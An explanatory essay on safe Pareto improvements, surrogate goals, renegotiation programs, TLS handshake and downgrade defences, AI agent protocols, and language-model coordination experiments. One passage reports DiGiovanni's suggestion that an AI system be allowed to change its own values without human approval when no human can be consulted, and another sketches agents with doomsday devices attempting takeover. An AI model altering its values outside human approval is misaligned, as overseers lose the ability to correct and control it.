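The second assumption is plausible for the two desert games, but it could fail if a commission attached some meaning to the names. For example, an expert who thinks in terms of armies might become bolder when only leaders are going.

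Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that one game is a safe Pareto improvement on another exactly when each outcome of the old game can be matched with the outcomes that could occur in the new game if that outcome would have occurred in the old one, and all of these are at least as good for every player as the old outcome.

Under the two assumptions, deciding whether such an improvement exists is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed improvement quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Ten actions can be paired with ten others in more than 3.6 million ways, and the number grows very fast as actions are added. Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that the problem becomes much easier if the players can create new actions and attach any feasible payoffs to the results. A computer can then find an improvement in time polynomial in the size of the game.

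### When one side changes its own goals

Sometimes a single player can produce the improvement. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource that robot 2 manages. Robot 1 would steal by default, so robot 2 controls access tightly, which slows both robots down. If robot 1's owner commits it not to steal, robot 2 can relax. The robots must also choose between two projects and disagree about which is better, so the owner also changes what robot 1 values so that this argument goes as it would have gone before.

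A surrogate goal protects against threats in a similar way. Suppose agent 2 tells its negotiators to value a worthless flagpole as highly as the ferry. Agent 1 can then threaten to knock down the flagpole instead of closing the ferry. If the talks fail and agent 1 carries out that threat, agent 2 loses nothing it originally cared about.

Agent 2's negotiators must give way to the new threat as readily as to the old one, or agent 1 will go back to threatening the ferry. Agent 1 should also lose slightly less by carrying out the new threat, so that it prefers that threat to the old one. The difference should be small because, as *Surrogate goals and private information* points out, a target's bargaining position gets worse when the threatener loses less by carrying out the substitute threat. If agent 1 lost nothing by knocking down the flagpole, the ransom would rise from 0.4 to 0.5, and agent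 2 would end up with 2 instead of 2.1.

### Which improvement?

The bridge game is also easy to improve on. Suppose each town leaves the choice of site to a representative. If the representatives choose the same site, the towns build there. If not, the towns use a lottery that picks A with probability w. The representatives must still bargain as though a mismatch were worth nothing. For any w between 0 and 1, this arrangement can't leave either town worse off.

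But the towns then have to choose w. If the representatives play the original mixed equilibrium, they fail to match 52% of the time, and the towns expect

1.2 + 0.52 × (2 + w) and 1.2 + 0.52 × (3 − w)

Agent 1 gets 2.76 if w is 1 and 2.24 if w is 0, and agent 2 gets the reverse. Their gains over the default are exactly 52% of the payoffs on the bridge game's frontier, so the two towns are playing the bridge game again at about half the size.

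A game can have many safe Pareto improvements that favour different players, and players who insist on different ones may get none of them. DiGiovanni lists this selection problem among the main risks to the approach, and renegotiation programs partly address it.

The dispute over w is less dangerous than the original dispute. If the towns can't agree on w, they go back to the default and still expect 1.2 each, whereas a mismatch in the original game leaves them with nothing. The problem also matters less when the default could end in disaster and every proposed improvement would prevent it. A country that might otherwise suffer a devastating war has good reason to accept an improvement that favours its rival.

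### Promises that others can check afterwards

It can be hard to prove that a representative really treats a harmless clash as a war, particularly if the representative is a person. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for improvements that rely only on promises whose violation would be visible in the players' actions. Reputation or a legal contract could enforce such promises. The players can also make every decision themselves, without representatives who value the outcomes differently.

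One approach uses a "token game". For example, two countries might dispute part of a seaway that melting ice has opened, which each can claim by announcement or with its navy. They agree to write down their choices and reveal them at the same time. The written choices have no direct effect, but both countries have promised to act on them according to a fixed table.

| What they write | Default payoffs | Token game payoffs | What they then do |
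|---|---|---|---|
| Both "announce" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 20% joint control, 40% country 1 takes the whole seaway, 40% country 2 does |
| Country 1 "navy", country 2 "announce" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | 2/3 country 1 takes the whole seaway, 1/3 country 2 does |
| Country 1 "announce", country 2 "navy" | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | 1/3 country 1 takes the whole seaway, 2/3 country 2 does |
| Both "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | 50% joint control, 50% war |

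The new payoffs are a rescaled copy of the old ones. A payoff of v becomes

0.6v + 2

so the countries should write down whatever they would otherwise have done, and every outcome is at least as good for both. This works even if each country confidently expects to get 5 by default. No ordinary deal could satisfy two such countries, because none gives both more than 3.5.

The token game keeps a real risk of war on purpose, to preserve the countries' original reasons for restraint. If joint control always followed when both countries wrote "navy", each would get 2 in that case. Writing "navy" would then never do worse than writing "announce", so both would write it.

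This method can't help the towns. A match already puts them on the frontier, so the token game has to leave (3, 2) and (2, 3) as they are. The only rescaling that does this also leaves every other payoff unchanged, so a mismatch still gives both towns zero. The seaway has room for improvement because its peaceful outcomes are also inefficient.

A player can also promise not to take certain actions, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld call disarmament. In one example, Alice, a lawyer, negotiates a contract with Bob. She would put loopholes in the fine print, so Bob insists on a simple contract, which is worse for both of them than a more complicated one without loopholes. If Alice credibly promises to leave out loopholes, Bob accepts the more complicated contract. Each player's payoff is then 1 higher whatever the two demand, so neither has a reason to change their demands.

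Deciding whether any disarmament would be a safe Pareto improvement is again NP-complete. With token games, a computer can solve the problem in polynomial time if the players can use lotteries, as the seaway countries do.

The towns could do better if each could prove what it would have done by default. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if all players can prove this and commit to act on the result, a safe improvement exists whenever the default might lead to an inefficient outcome. The towns could then follow their original plans if these matched and toss a coin if they didn't. But a town that heard about the coin before writing down its plan might write a more stubborn one.

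### Better than which default?

Oesterheld also raises an objection to the theory in *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. The theorems show that a safe Pareto improvement is better than the default, but not that it is better than the players' other options. In the desert game, the default is to tell the commissions to do their best in the original game. A country could instead order its commission to demand the desert with an army whatever happens, and the theorems don't show that the new instructions are better than this order.

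Ordinary delegation, the default, seems a natural point of comparison if the countries would certainly have used it otherwise. But a country clever enough to change its commission's goals has probably also thought of making aggressive commitments, so its rival may question whether to treat ordinary delegation as the alternative.

DiGiovanni describes two responses. The first is to look for a change that improves on every strategy the agents might have started with, so that no default has a special status. DiGiovanni and colleagues aim to do this with renegotiation programs. The second, which Oesterheld discusses, is to separate the decisions, so that an agent adopts a surrogate goal before it considers other commitments. It then makes its demands knowing that threats will target something it now cares about.

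An agent may not want to take part even when doing so would improve on every possible starting strategy, because it may fear that its willingness will change how the others bargain.

### If failure is milder, why not demand more?

Agents who expect a mild failure may make higher demands, just as people with insurance may take more risks. In the desert game, if something reduces the harm of war, both countries can end up worse off when their commissions respond by playing the new symmetric equilibrium than they would if the commissions ignored the change.

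| Payoff of war to each country | Chance of war if commissions respond | Expected payoff if they ignore the change | Expected payoff if they respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 6% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| −2 | 11% | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| −1 | 25% | 0.88 | 0.50 |

When war is less harmful, the commissions demand the desert more often, and the extra wars more than cancel the benefit. Similarly, the prospect of further talks made the towns in Farrell's model more stubborn. To avoid this effect, Oesterheld and Conitzer have the commissions treat a clash as though it were still a war.

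That instruction fixes how the commissions respond to a clash, but a country could anticipate the whole arrangement and choose a more aggressive commission. DiGiovanni therefore suggests that agents will take part only if the arrangement gives the others no reason to raise their demands, and offers two ways to make this precise:

- **Participation independence:** an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if the other side had not taken part.
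- **Foreknowledge independence:** an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part.

Suppose an AI system expects its rival to accept a simulated war, and so decides to demand 60%. It sticks to 60% whether or not the rival accepts, which satisfies participation independence. But if it had known that the rival would refuse, it would have demanded only 50%. It therefore violates foreknowledge independence, and if the rival does refuse, the higher demand makes a real war more likely.

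Participation independence is simple to justify, because an agent that joins an arrangement with someone who satisfies this condition has no worse a bargaining position than if it had refused. DiGiovanni says the precise argument for foreknowledge independence is less clear, but that condition would at least stop an attempt to prevent conflict from making conflict with outsiders more likely. Both definitions are provisional.

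Neither condition covers a rival that stays outside the arrangement and demands more from those who join. DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out by assuming that agents don't expect rivals to do this. If an agent offers a milder fallback only to rivals that don't bargain harder against participants, a rival that bargains harder loses that fallback, so the agent shouldn't expect rivals to bargain harder.

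This seems reasonable for rivals that can read the offer in detail. A rival that fears being exploited through such details might respond only to whether the agent takes part, and demand more from every participant. DiGiovanni also notes that one of the published programs offers its fallback unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation, and expects a conditional offer to fix this.

Agents must also be able to check what the others would have done in other circumstances. They may be able to do this by reading another agent's program, but it is harder with a government or with an AI system whose developers chose its demands years earlier. A surrogate goal might be easier to verify, because the other side may only need to see that the system has adopted the goal and then made its own decisions.

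A surrogate goal could still fail if the system adopts it after setting its demands, because the system would have set them when it had nothing to lose from someone carrying out a threat against that goal. Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. DiGiovanni gives the example of a rule that forbids an AI system from changing its values without human approval. The rule is meant to prevent misalignment, but if a war had killed everyone who could give approval, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult a human.

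## Renegotiation programs and the payoff floor they guarantee

DiGiovanni and colleagues change only what agents' programs do after a negotiation fails, whereas a surrogate goal changes what an agent values. They use a program game but don't assume that the players reach a Nash equilibrium. Each player submits the program that does best given its beliefs about the other's program, and those beliefs may be wrong. A combination of such programs and beliefs is called a subjective equilibrium.

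The two principals who couldn't schedule a meeting were in a subjective equilibrium, since each submitted "always my slot" believing the other would probably give way. Their payoffs were (3, 1) at slot 1, (1, 3) at slot 2 and (1, 1) at slot 3.

### A default and a second chance

A renegotiation program has two parts. One is an ordinary program, its default. The other is a renegotiation function, which proposes a replacement for each outcome that is at least as good for both players. The program works like this:

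1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it plays its default.
2. Otherwise, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. It compares the replacements that the two functions propose for that outcome.
4. If the proposals match, it plays its part in the replacement. If they don't, it does what its default would have done.

Suppose both principals keep "always my slot" as the default and propose slot 3 whenever their choices clash. They then meet at slot 3 and get 1 each.

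In a higher-stakes example from DiGiovanni, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor AI system. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, both make the same demands, but if the talks fail, each proposes that they try to take over without doomsday devices. They still end up in conflict, though a less destructive one.

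To see why a player would want such a program, compare it with its default alone:

- If the other program doesn't renegotiate, the player's default runs as before.
- If the other program renegotiates but proposes something different, both defaults run as before.
- If the proposals match, the result is at least as good for both players.

So the renegotiation program never does worse, however likely the player thinks each case is. This assumes that no program treats another worse just for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues think such punishment is implausible when the willing program behaves no differently towards a program that would punish it. They also assume that a player who expects the same payoff either way chooses to renegotiate.

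### Accepting more than one outcome

The improvement depends on the proposals matching, and getting them to match is the selection problem for safe Pareto improvements. After a clash, principal 1 could just as well propose slot 1 and principal 2 slot 2. Either slot would be better than no meeting, but the proposals don't match, so the meeting still doesn't happen. Two towns whose defaults clash could likewise propose A and B, which repeats the bridge game.

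The repair first has each program specify a set of outcomes it would accept. If the two sets overlap, a selection function picks an outcome from the overlap, chosen so that no other outcome there would make one player better off without making the other worse off. If the sets don't overlap, the defaults stand.

Suppose the principals can also use lotteries over the slots, and principal 1 accepts every outcome that gives principal 2 at most 1. This includes slot 1 and slot 3. Two kinds of partner show the advantage:

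- A stubborn principal 2 accepts only outcomes that give principal 1 at most 1. The best outcome in the overlap is slot 3, so principal 1 gets 1 instead of nothing.
- A more flexible principal 2 also accepts slot 1. They meet at slot 1 and principal 1 gets 3.

With a single proposal, principal 1 would have to choose between protecting itself from the stubborn partner and getting its favourite slot from the flexible one.

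Two stubborn principals end up at the Pareto meet minimum of (1, 1), as they would under the simplest version of Yudkowsky's rule. But players with other beliefs might name other sets, so the next step is to find, for any set, an addition that its owner would be willing to make.

### Why the set must depend on the other program

Adding the Pareto meet minimum to every set can backfire. Suppose principal 1 starts with all the outcomes that give principal 2 at most 0.8. This is an odd choice, but the guarantee has to cover it. The table shows what happens if principal 1 always adds slot 3, with principal 1's payoff listed first.

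| What principal 2 accepts | Result with the original set | Result with slot 3 added |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes that give principal 1 at most 1 | 1, 0.8 | 1, 1 |
| Everything | 2.4, 0.8 | 2.4, 0.8 or 1, 1 |

When principal 1 faces the accommodating partner in the bottom row, the addition gives the selection function a second possible outcome, and principal 1 could lose 1.4.

DiGiovanni and colleagues avoid this by letting a program's set depend on the other program. Principal 1's program first works out what would happen without any addition. It then adds every feasible outcome that meets two conditions:

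- Principal 2 gets exactly what it would have got anyway, or its Pareto meet minimum payoff if that is higher.
- Principal 1 gets at least what it would have got anyway, and at least its own Pareto meet minimum payoff.

These outcomes are called principal 1's Pareto meet projection. In the top row, the projection runs from (1, 1) to (3, 1), and the principals meet at slot 3. In the bottom row, it runs from (2.4, 1) to (3, 1), and they meet at slot 1, which both prefer to the original result.

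A larger addition would be risky. If principal 1 also offered a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, worth 2 to each principal, a principal 2 that would have accepted slot 1 could refuse it and get the coin toss instead.

The selection function must also leave no one worse off when the overlap gains only outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as its previous choice. For example, suppose the overlap contains (2.4, 0.8) and (0.9, 1.5), and the function picks the first pair. Adding (2.4, 1) must not make it switch to (0.9, 1.5), because principal 1 would then regret the addition. A function that always picks the outcome with the largest product of payoffs, and breaks ties in a fixed way, meets this condition.

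### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem assumes that both players know all the payoffs, can read each other's programs exactly and use the same selection function. It also makes two assumptions about what they believe:

- A program that never renegotiates responds to a renegotiation program as it would to that program's default.
- Nobody punishes a harmless extension. If one player adds only its projection, the other's set stays the same or gains outcomes from that projection.

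Suppose some player gets less than its Pareto meet minimum payoff in a subjective equilibrium, and every player then adds its projection. By the theorem, the new programs are still best replies to the same beliefs, and every player gets at least its Pareto meet minimum payoff.

The proof compares each program with its extended version, against every opponent the player considers possible:

- If the opponent accepts none of the added outcomes, nothing changes.
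- If the opponent accepts some of them and the players already had a deal, the condition on the selection function ensures that the new deal is at least as good for both.
- If the opponent accepts some of them and the players had no deal, they get one of the added outcomes, which is at least as good for both as the clash.

The extension therefore never hurts the player who adds it. When both players extend their sets, the two projections always share an outcome. After a clash between the towns, agent 1's projection runs from (2, 2) to (3, 2) and agent 2's from (2, 2) to (2, 3). They meet at (2, 2), which the towns can achieve with a shared lottery.

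Rabin showed that players who talk before they act are guaranteed the same payoffs, but only if they have correct expectations about each other's strategies. Renegotiation programs provide the guarantee even when those expectations are badly wrong. Macé and colleagues also contrast their result with Yudkowsky's proposal, which reaches this point when everyone follows it but has no proof that each player would want to follow it.

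Players only weakly prefer to extend the set of outcomes they accept, because an extension that never lowers a player's payoff may also never raise it, given what the player believes. The guarantee therefore requires players to accept more outcomes when doing so does not change their expected payoff.

The guaranteed payoff can also be low. Macé and colleagues describe two countries that dispute territory worth 100, where each would lose 50 in a war. Each country's worst efficient deal is to get none of the territory, so the Pareto meet minimum is (0, 0). Both countries are sure to avoid the losses of war, but neither is sure to gain anything from the territory. The towns' guarantee of 2 is higher only because each town still does fairly well at the other's favourite site.

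### Would anybody punish the extension?

Macé and colleagues called the assumptions about beliefs mild. They argued that the extension improves the opponent's payoff only as much as needed to bring it up to its Pareto meet minimum, so the opponent has no reason to respond by accepting less.

That argument treats the opponent's set as fixed, so it leaves out how the extension changes what a principal stands to lose by holding out. Suppose principal 2 can either accept slot 1, which gives it a certain payoff of 1, or refuse it in the hope that principal 1 will accept slot 2. Principal 2 thinks refusing has a 20% chance of working.

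| Principal 1's program | Principal 2 accepts slot 1 | Principal 2 holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extension | 1 | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 |
| With the extension | 1 | 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 |

Without the extension, holding out is worthwhile for principal 2 only if it has more than a one in three chance of working. With the extension, any chance is enough, because principal 2 still gets 1 at slot 3 if holding out fails. In that case principal 1 gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have got at slot 1. Principal 2 expects to gain by refusing slot 1, so the refusal isn't a pointless punishment.

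The theorem still holds because it assumes that nobody responds like this, but the example weakens the case for that assumption. DiGiovanni credits the objection to Lukas Finnveden.

DiGiovanni's suggested conditional offer would remove this gain. If principal 1's program extended its set only for an opponent that doesn't bargain harder because of the extension, principal 2 would again get 0.6 from holding out. The change still needs formal confirmation.

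### Why the guarantee stops there

Both principals would prefer a coin toss between slots 1 and 2 to a meeting at slot 3. But if each is nearly certain that the other will accept its favourite slot, neither has a reason to accept anything that gives the other a payoff above 1, so they meet at slot 3.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that making the programs renegotiate several times may achieve very little, even if both players must be strictly better off after every round. Each player might make only small concessions because it expects these to be enough for the other to end up offering it nearly everything. With ten rounds, the players could raise the most they allow each other from 1 to 1.01, then 1.02, and so on up to 1.1. Both would gain in every round but finish with only 1.1 each.

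The concessions can be arbitrarily small. So in games where the players can't all get their best payoffs at once, some beliefs keep them arbitrarily close to the Pareto meet minimum, however many rounds they have. These beliefs satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so no theorem with the same assumptions could guarantee a meaningfully higher payoff.

### Are agents indifferent among selection functions?

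Renegotiation challenges premise 1 of the regress argument, because the agents improve on a failed negotiation without settling who gets the better deal. But they still need to share a selection function, and such functions can favor one agent. One function might always pick the outcome in the overlap that is best for agent 1, and another the outcome that is best for agent 2. If the agents have to bargain over which function to use, the regress continues.

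DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that they don't, because choosing a function is a problem of pure coordination, like choosing a programming language. The argument goes as follows:

1. Under a given selection function, the agents' sets lead to some outcome.
2. The agents could have named sets that contain only that outcome.
3. Any other selection function would then have to pick it, because the overlap would contain nothing else.
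4. The agents can therefore reach the same outcomes under every selection function.
5. So it is reasonable for them to expect the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, whichever function they use.

If step 5 is right, nobody has a reason to object to any function. For example, if two towns both accept either site, they build at A under a function that favours agent 1. Under a function that favours agent 2, they can still build at A if agent 1 accepts only A.

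The paper's appendix turns this into a procedure. Each agent submits a list with one program for every possible selection function. An arbitrarily chosen agent names a function, and the others then name theirs in turn. If they all name the same function, they run their programs for it. Otherwise, they run their defaults. The procedure is a meta-protocol too, but this is harmless if no agent cares which function is chosen.

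The first four steps follow logically, but step 5 is a claim about psychology or about how agents reason. Macé and colleagues state it as the condition that a player doesn't believe the choice of function will affect how aggressively the others bargain.

This could fail in a small version of the bridge game. Suppose each town accepts either both sites or only its favourite, and the selection function picks A whenever both towns accept both. If the sets of accepted sites don't overlap, the towns get nothing.

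| | Agent 2 accepts both | Agent 2 accepts only B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 accepts both** | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| **Agent 1 accepts only A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

Agent 1 never does worse by accepting both sites, and does better if agent 2 accepts only B. If agent 2 expects agent 1 to notice this, it will accept only B and get 3. The function therefore ends up favouring agent 2, although it appears to favour agent 1. Guaranteeing each town 2 if their sets don't overlap would give agent 2 even more reason to accept only B, because it could no longer lose anything by doing so.

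If the function picked B instead, the same reasoning would lead to A. Towns that reason this way would disagree about which function to use, because each would want the one that seemed to favour the other town. Towns that simply accept both sites would also disagree, because each would prefer the function that picks its own favourite. The first four steps imply that both functions have the same equilibrium outcomes, but the choice of function can still change which outcome the towns expect.

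Step 5 is most plausible for agents that decide what to hold out for before they write their programs. If the selection function changes, a town determined to build at A will adjust its code so that it still accepts only A. The step is less plausible for agents that take cues from the procedure. People in experiments were far more likely to follow an outsider's suggestion when it treated them equally, and a selection function that picked the fairest outcome might similarly lead agents to expect a fair deal.

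The guarantee doesn't depend on which suitable selection function the agents share, and that choice affects only what they get above the guarantee. If each town accepts only deals that give the other at most 2, the best deal in the overlap is (2, 2), and every selection function picks it.

The towns might not share a selection function. In the published construction, programs renegotiate only with programs that use the same one, so towns that insist on different functions are left with their defaults. A looser test that lets programs renegotiate whenever their functions pick the same outcome could help. Two towns at their most stubborn would then reach (2, 2) without agreeing on a function.

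This improves on bargaining over bargaining solutions. Van Damme's mechanism restricts which rules the parties can name, so they can't undo its effect by naming different ones. Selection functions leave the agents free to do that, though they might not use this freedom as step 5 predicts.

### Moving first and thinking alike

The theorem assumes that the agents commit independently. If one can announce its program first, it may influence what the other submits. Suppose principal 1 publicly commits to slot 1, with slot 3 as an unconditional fallback. Principal 2 gets a payoff of 1 from either slot, so it no longer has a reason to accept slot 1. Without the fallback, refusing slot 1 would leave principal 2 with nothing, so a first mover may prefer to leave the fallback out. A first mover's willingness to renegotiate could also reveal private information, such as a fear of conflict.

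Macé and colleagues mention unpublished work on agents that move in sequence. This work needs stronger assumptions about beliefs, and its programs satisfy participation independence and renegotiate only with others that do. In the 2026 research agenda, DiGiovanni reports that the core argument doesn't seem to need simultaneous commitments, but says this needs a more careful check. The answer affects when to adopt a renegotiation program, because an agent that waits too long could lose the opportunity if agents are harder to persuade once somebody else has moved.

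Agents that think alike pose a different problem, because the proof changes one player's program while holding fixed that player's beliefs about the other player's program. If two principals run nearly identical software, one's choice is evidence of the other's.

Suppose principal 1 always insists on slot 1 and expects principal 2 to give way half the time if neither has a fallback. Its expected payoff is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If principal 1 adds a fallback, it infers that principal 2 has probably added one too and will give way only 20% of the time. Its expected payoff then falls to 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. Adding the fallback would never lower principal 1's payoff against any fixed program, but it is evidence that principal 2's program is less likely to give way.

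Macé and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that each agent either considers this evidence negligible or ignores it. Causal decision theorists would ignore it because they consider only what their choices cause. DiGiovanni adds that advanced AI systems might respond to the beliefs or decision theory behind a commitment, as well as to the commitment itself, and plans to study this.

Private information about payoffs is another gap, because agents can't find the Pareto meet minimum without knowing what each outcome is worth to everyone. DiGiovanni and colleagues expect they can extend their results to this case by using programs that disclose such information only under certain conditions.

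### Selling the risk of disagreement

Most agents can't read each other as precisely as these programs do. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses an approach that doesn't require such precision. Players jointly commit to a token game before they play, and they need not agree on what would have happened otherwise. The paper also allows players to destroy some of their own payoff, pay each other or make contracts with outsiders. In tests on randomly generated games, these additions, especially payments between players, produced larger improvements than earlier methods did, and produced them substantially more often.

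Like an ordinary token game, destroying payoffs or paying each other doesn't help the towns, because a match at either site already produces the full 5.

Contracts with outsiders are more powerful. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that these contracts make a safe improvement possible in essentially any game where the players' combined payoff can vary. The players create a financial contract tied to the result of the token game and sell it to an outsider.

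The bridge game illustrates this if its payoffs are in money. Each town writes down a site. If the sites match, they build there. If not, they toss a coin, build at the site it picks, and give the bridge's whole value of 5 to an investor. A mismatch still leaves the towns with nothing, so they have the same reasons as before to insist or give way. An investor who expects a mismatch 52% of the time would pay up to 2.6 for this contract in advance. If the investor pays 2.6 and the towns split it equally, each expects 1.2 from the game plus 1.3 from the investor, for a total of 2.5, as much as from a fair coin toss.

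The investor would have to trust that the towns hadn't secretly agreed on a site. Both towns must also sign the contract, whereas each can adopt a renegotiation program by itself. Before signing, they must agree on how to divide the 2.6.

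## Protocol negotiation in software and among AI agents

A web browser and a server that have never been in contact also need a common protocol before they can cooperate. They must use the same encryption rules, and the messages they send to agree on those rules must be in a format both can already read. They do this every time somebody opens a secure web page.

### A fixed first message

The rules for this come from Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard that encrypts most web traffic. The engineer Eric Rescorla, in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, sets out the opening exchange, known as the handshake. In outline, it works like this:

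1. The browser sends a message called the ClientHello. It contains a random number and lists of the TLS versions, ciphers and key-exchange methods that the browser supports, with its favourites first.
2. The server ignores any option it doesn't recognise, chooses from the rest and replies with its choices.
3. If the lists leave the server with nothing it can use, it ends the connection.
4. Otherwise, both sides compute shared keys and use them to check that they saw the same handshake.

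The browser usually includes its half of a key exchange in its first message, the ClientHello, so it has to guess which method the server will choose. If the guess is wrong, the server can request one corrected ClientHello. A browser that receives a second such request must end the connection, which keeps the negotiation short.

The regress stops at the format of the ClientHello. The browser and the server can use it without first negotiating because their programmers followed the same published standard. The format now works like one of Lewis's conventions, since a program that changed it while others did not would be unable to connect.

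Version negotiation in TLS has become very hard to change. In older versions of TLS, one field of the browser's first message, the ClientHello, gave the highest version the browser supported. A server that didn't know that version was supposed to reply with an older one, but many servers refused the connection. TLS 1.3 browsers therefore always put the number for TLS 1.2 in that field and list the versions they support in a later part of the message, which older servers skip.

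### Downgrade attacks

Browsers and servers often accept an older version of TLS if the alternative is no connection. In a downgrade attack, someone who controls the network between them deletes the strong options from the list the browser sends, and the server picks a weak one, as it would for a browser that supported nothing better.

According to Packt's *TLS version 1.3*, a textbook chapter, each new version of TLS inherited the weaknesses of the last because it had to be backward compatible. By version 1.2, TLS had accumulated 319 combinations of ciphers and related methods, many of them outdated or insecure.

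TLS 1.3 has three main defences:

- **A check on the whole handshake.** Each side sends a code computed from all the handshake messages so far, using the new keys. If an attacker has altered the list, the codes don't match and the connection ends.
- **A warning marker.** A server that supports TLS 1.3 but has to settle for TLS 1.2 ends its random number with eight fixed bytes, the first seven of which spell "DOWNGRD". A browser that offered TLS 1.3 and sees this marker must end the connection, because both sides could have used the newer version.
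- **Fewer bad options.** TLS 1.3 leaves out the outdated ciphers, and Rescorla's text also forbids falling back to TLS 1.0 or 1.1. An attacker can't push the two sides towards an option that neither will accept.

The first defence lets the two sides start with no protection and confirm afterwards that nobody interfered. But its keys come from the negotiation it checks, so an attacker who forces a cipher weak enough to break quickly might be able to forge the code. The marker helps because in many TLS 1.2 connections the server signs the random number that contains it, so an attacker can't remove the marker unnoticed. The marker gives no protection with some older key-exchange methods, which lack this signature.

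In TLS, the server makes the final choice of cipher and needn't follow the browser's order of preference. This is a version of "agent 2 decides", one of the rules the towns disagreed over. It causes little trouble here because both sides need a secure connection, and it makes little difference to either which good cipher they use.

The same handshake would work differently for the towns, because the town that writes the list gets its favourite site. If agent 1 sent the list "A, B", agent 2 would choose B. Agent 1 would do better to list only A, leaving agent 2 to choose between a payoff of 2 and nothing. Both towns would therefore want to write the list.

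### Agora

TLS also relies on engineers to list the options in advance, which is harder to do for AI agents that may need to exchange almost anything. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) proposes Agora, a meta-protocol that lets agents write protocols as they need them.

Agents that have never dealt with each other can start by communicating in ordinary language. This is flexible, but each message requires a call to a large language model, which is slower and more expensive than running a short program. If two agents expect to repeat an exchange, they can agree on a protocol document, a plain-text description of the messages they will send. Each agent then has its language model write a program that handles its side of the exchange.

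Each document's identifier is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its text. An agent that sends a message includes the hash and at least one place to download the document. The receiver can check that the downloaded text matches the hash, so both agents can be sure they are using the same document without a central body to number the documents. If the receiver doesn't support the protocol, it can reply with a standard error message. The agents can also go back to ordinary language if a program fails.

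Marro and colleagues first tested Agora on two agents, one that managed bookings for guided tours of London and one that supplied weather forecasts. After a few rounds of negotiation, the agents agreed that the booking agent would send a place and a date, and the weather agent would return the temperature, the rainfall and one of four words describing the weather. Negotiating the protocol and writing the programs cost $0.043, while an exchange in ordinary language cost $0.020 on average, so the protocol paid for itself by the third use.

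A larger test had 85 assistants and 15 agents that provided services such as taxis and hotel rooms. They used three different language models and handled 1,000 requests. The total cost was $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with ordinary language alone. As agents shared their documents, they came to use the same protocols for the same tasks and called on the language models less often.

The researchers had told the agents where to find each other and supplied three databases for sharing documents. Agora sends its messages over HTTPS, so every negotiation starts with a TLS handshake. The agents' only reason to prefer one protocol to another was cost, and both sides saved money by agreeing.

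### The Agent Network Protocol

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is an open standard with a similar aim. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) describes its three layers. The bottom layer establishes who the agents are and encrypts their messages. Agents use the middle layer to choose a protocol and the top layer to find other agents and carry out tasks.

In ANP's middle layer, the meta-protocol layer, one agent sends a request in ordinary language with a list of candidate protocols. The other uses AI to decide whether it can accept one of them, and they continue the exchange until they agree or give up. They can also select Agora at this layer, which means using one meta-protocol to choose another. This extra level of regress is harmless because the agents already know how to make the first request.

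The *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025) warns that negotiating before every exchange would be slow and very expensive. It proposes that agents save the results and reuse them, either directly or as candidates in a later negotiation. How to reward agents for sharing results and how to pick the protocols everybody should use are still open problems.

*A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (2025) listed Agora as "Drafting" and ANP as "Landing". Comparisons published in 2026 still include both, and *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes Agora in detail. They usually appear alongside Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A), which rely on published specifications for the structure of messages. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) observes that negotiation over what messages mean is still "left to informal convention",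 and proposes an extra layer for it.

All these schemes mainly address compatibility. A weather agent gains nothing by insisting on Fahrenheit if the other agent can't read it. The white paper's question about who picks the common protocol is closer to the towns' problem, because an agent that has already paid for code would like the others to adopt the protocol that code uses.

### Language models in the bridge game

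Early language models did well in repeated games like the Prisoner's Dilemma but worse in games that require coordination, such as the battle of the sexes. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played ten-round games against each other and against simple fixed strategies. In the battle of the sexes, GPT-4 failed to adapt to a partner that took turns between the two options. It did better when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. The version that Akata, Schulz and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 added games with human players.

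Results soon came to depend heavily on the model. *FAIRGAME* (2025) reported that in repeated games, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up coordinating almost perfectly with a copy of itself, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Developers have since replaced all these models.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a one-shot test, which they illustrated with the same payoffs as the bridge game. Two copies of a model chose at the same time, without talking, and were told only that the other player was the same model. The researchers rotated the names of the actions so that a tendency to pick the first option wouldn't look like coordination. They scored the combined payoff so that 0 was the mixed equilibrium, 1 the best possible result and −1 the worst.

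In the battle of the sexes, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60. With the towns' payoffs, this would mean building a bridge 72% to 79% of the time, compared with 48% in the mixed equilibrium. Gemma 4 e4B, a small open model, scored −0.88, which would mean building a bridge 6% of the time. It did far worse than chance, probably because each copy reasoned the same way and chose its own favourite. Across the 13 models, size didn't predict performance.

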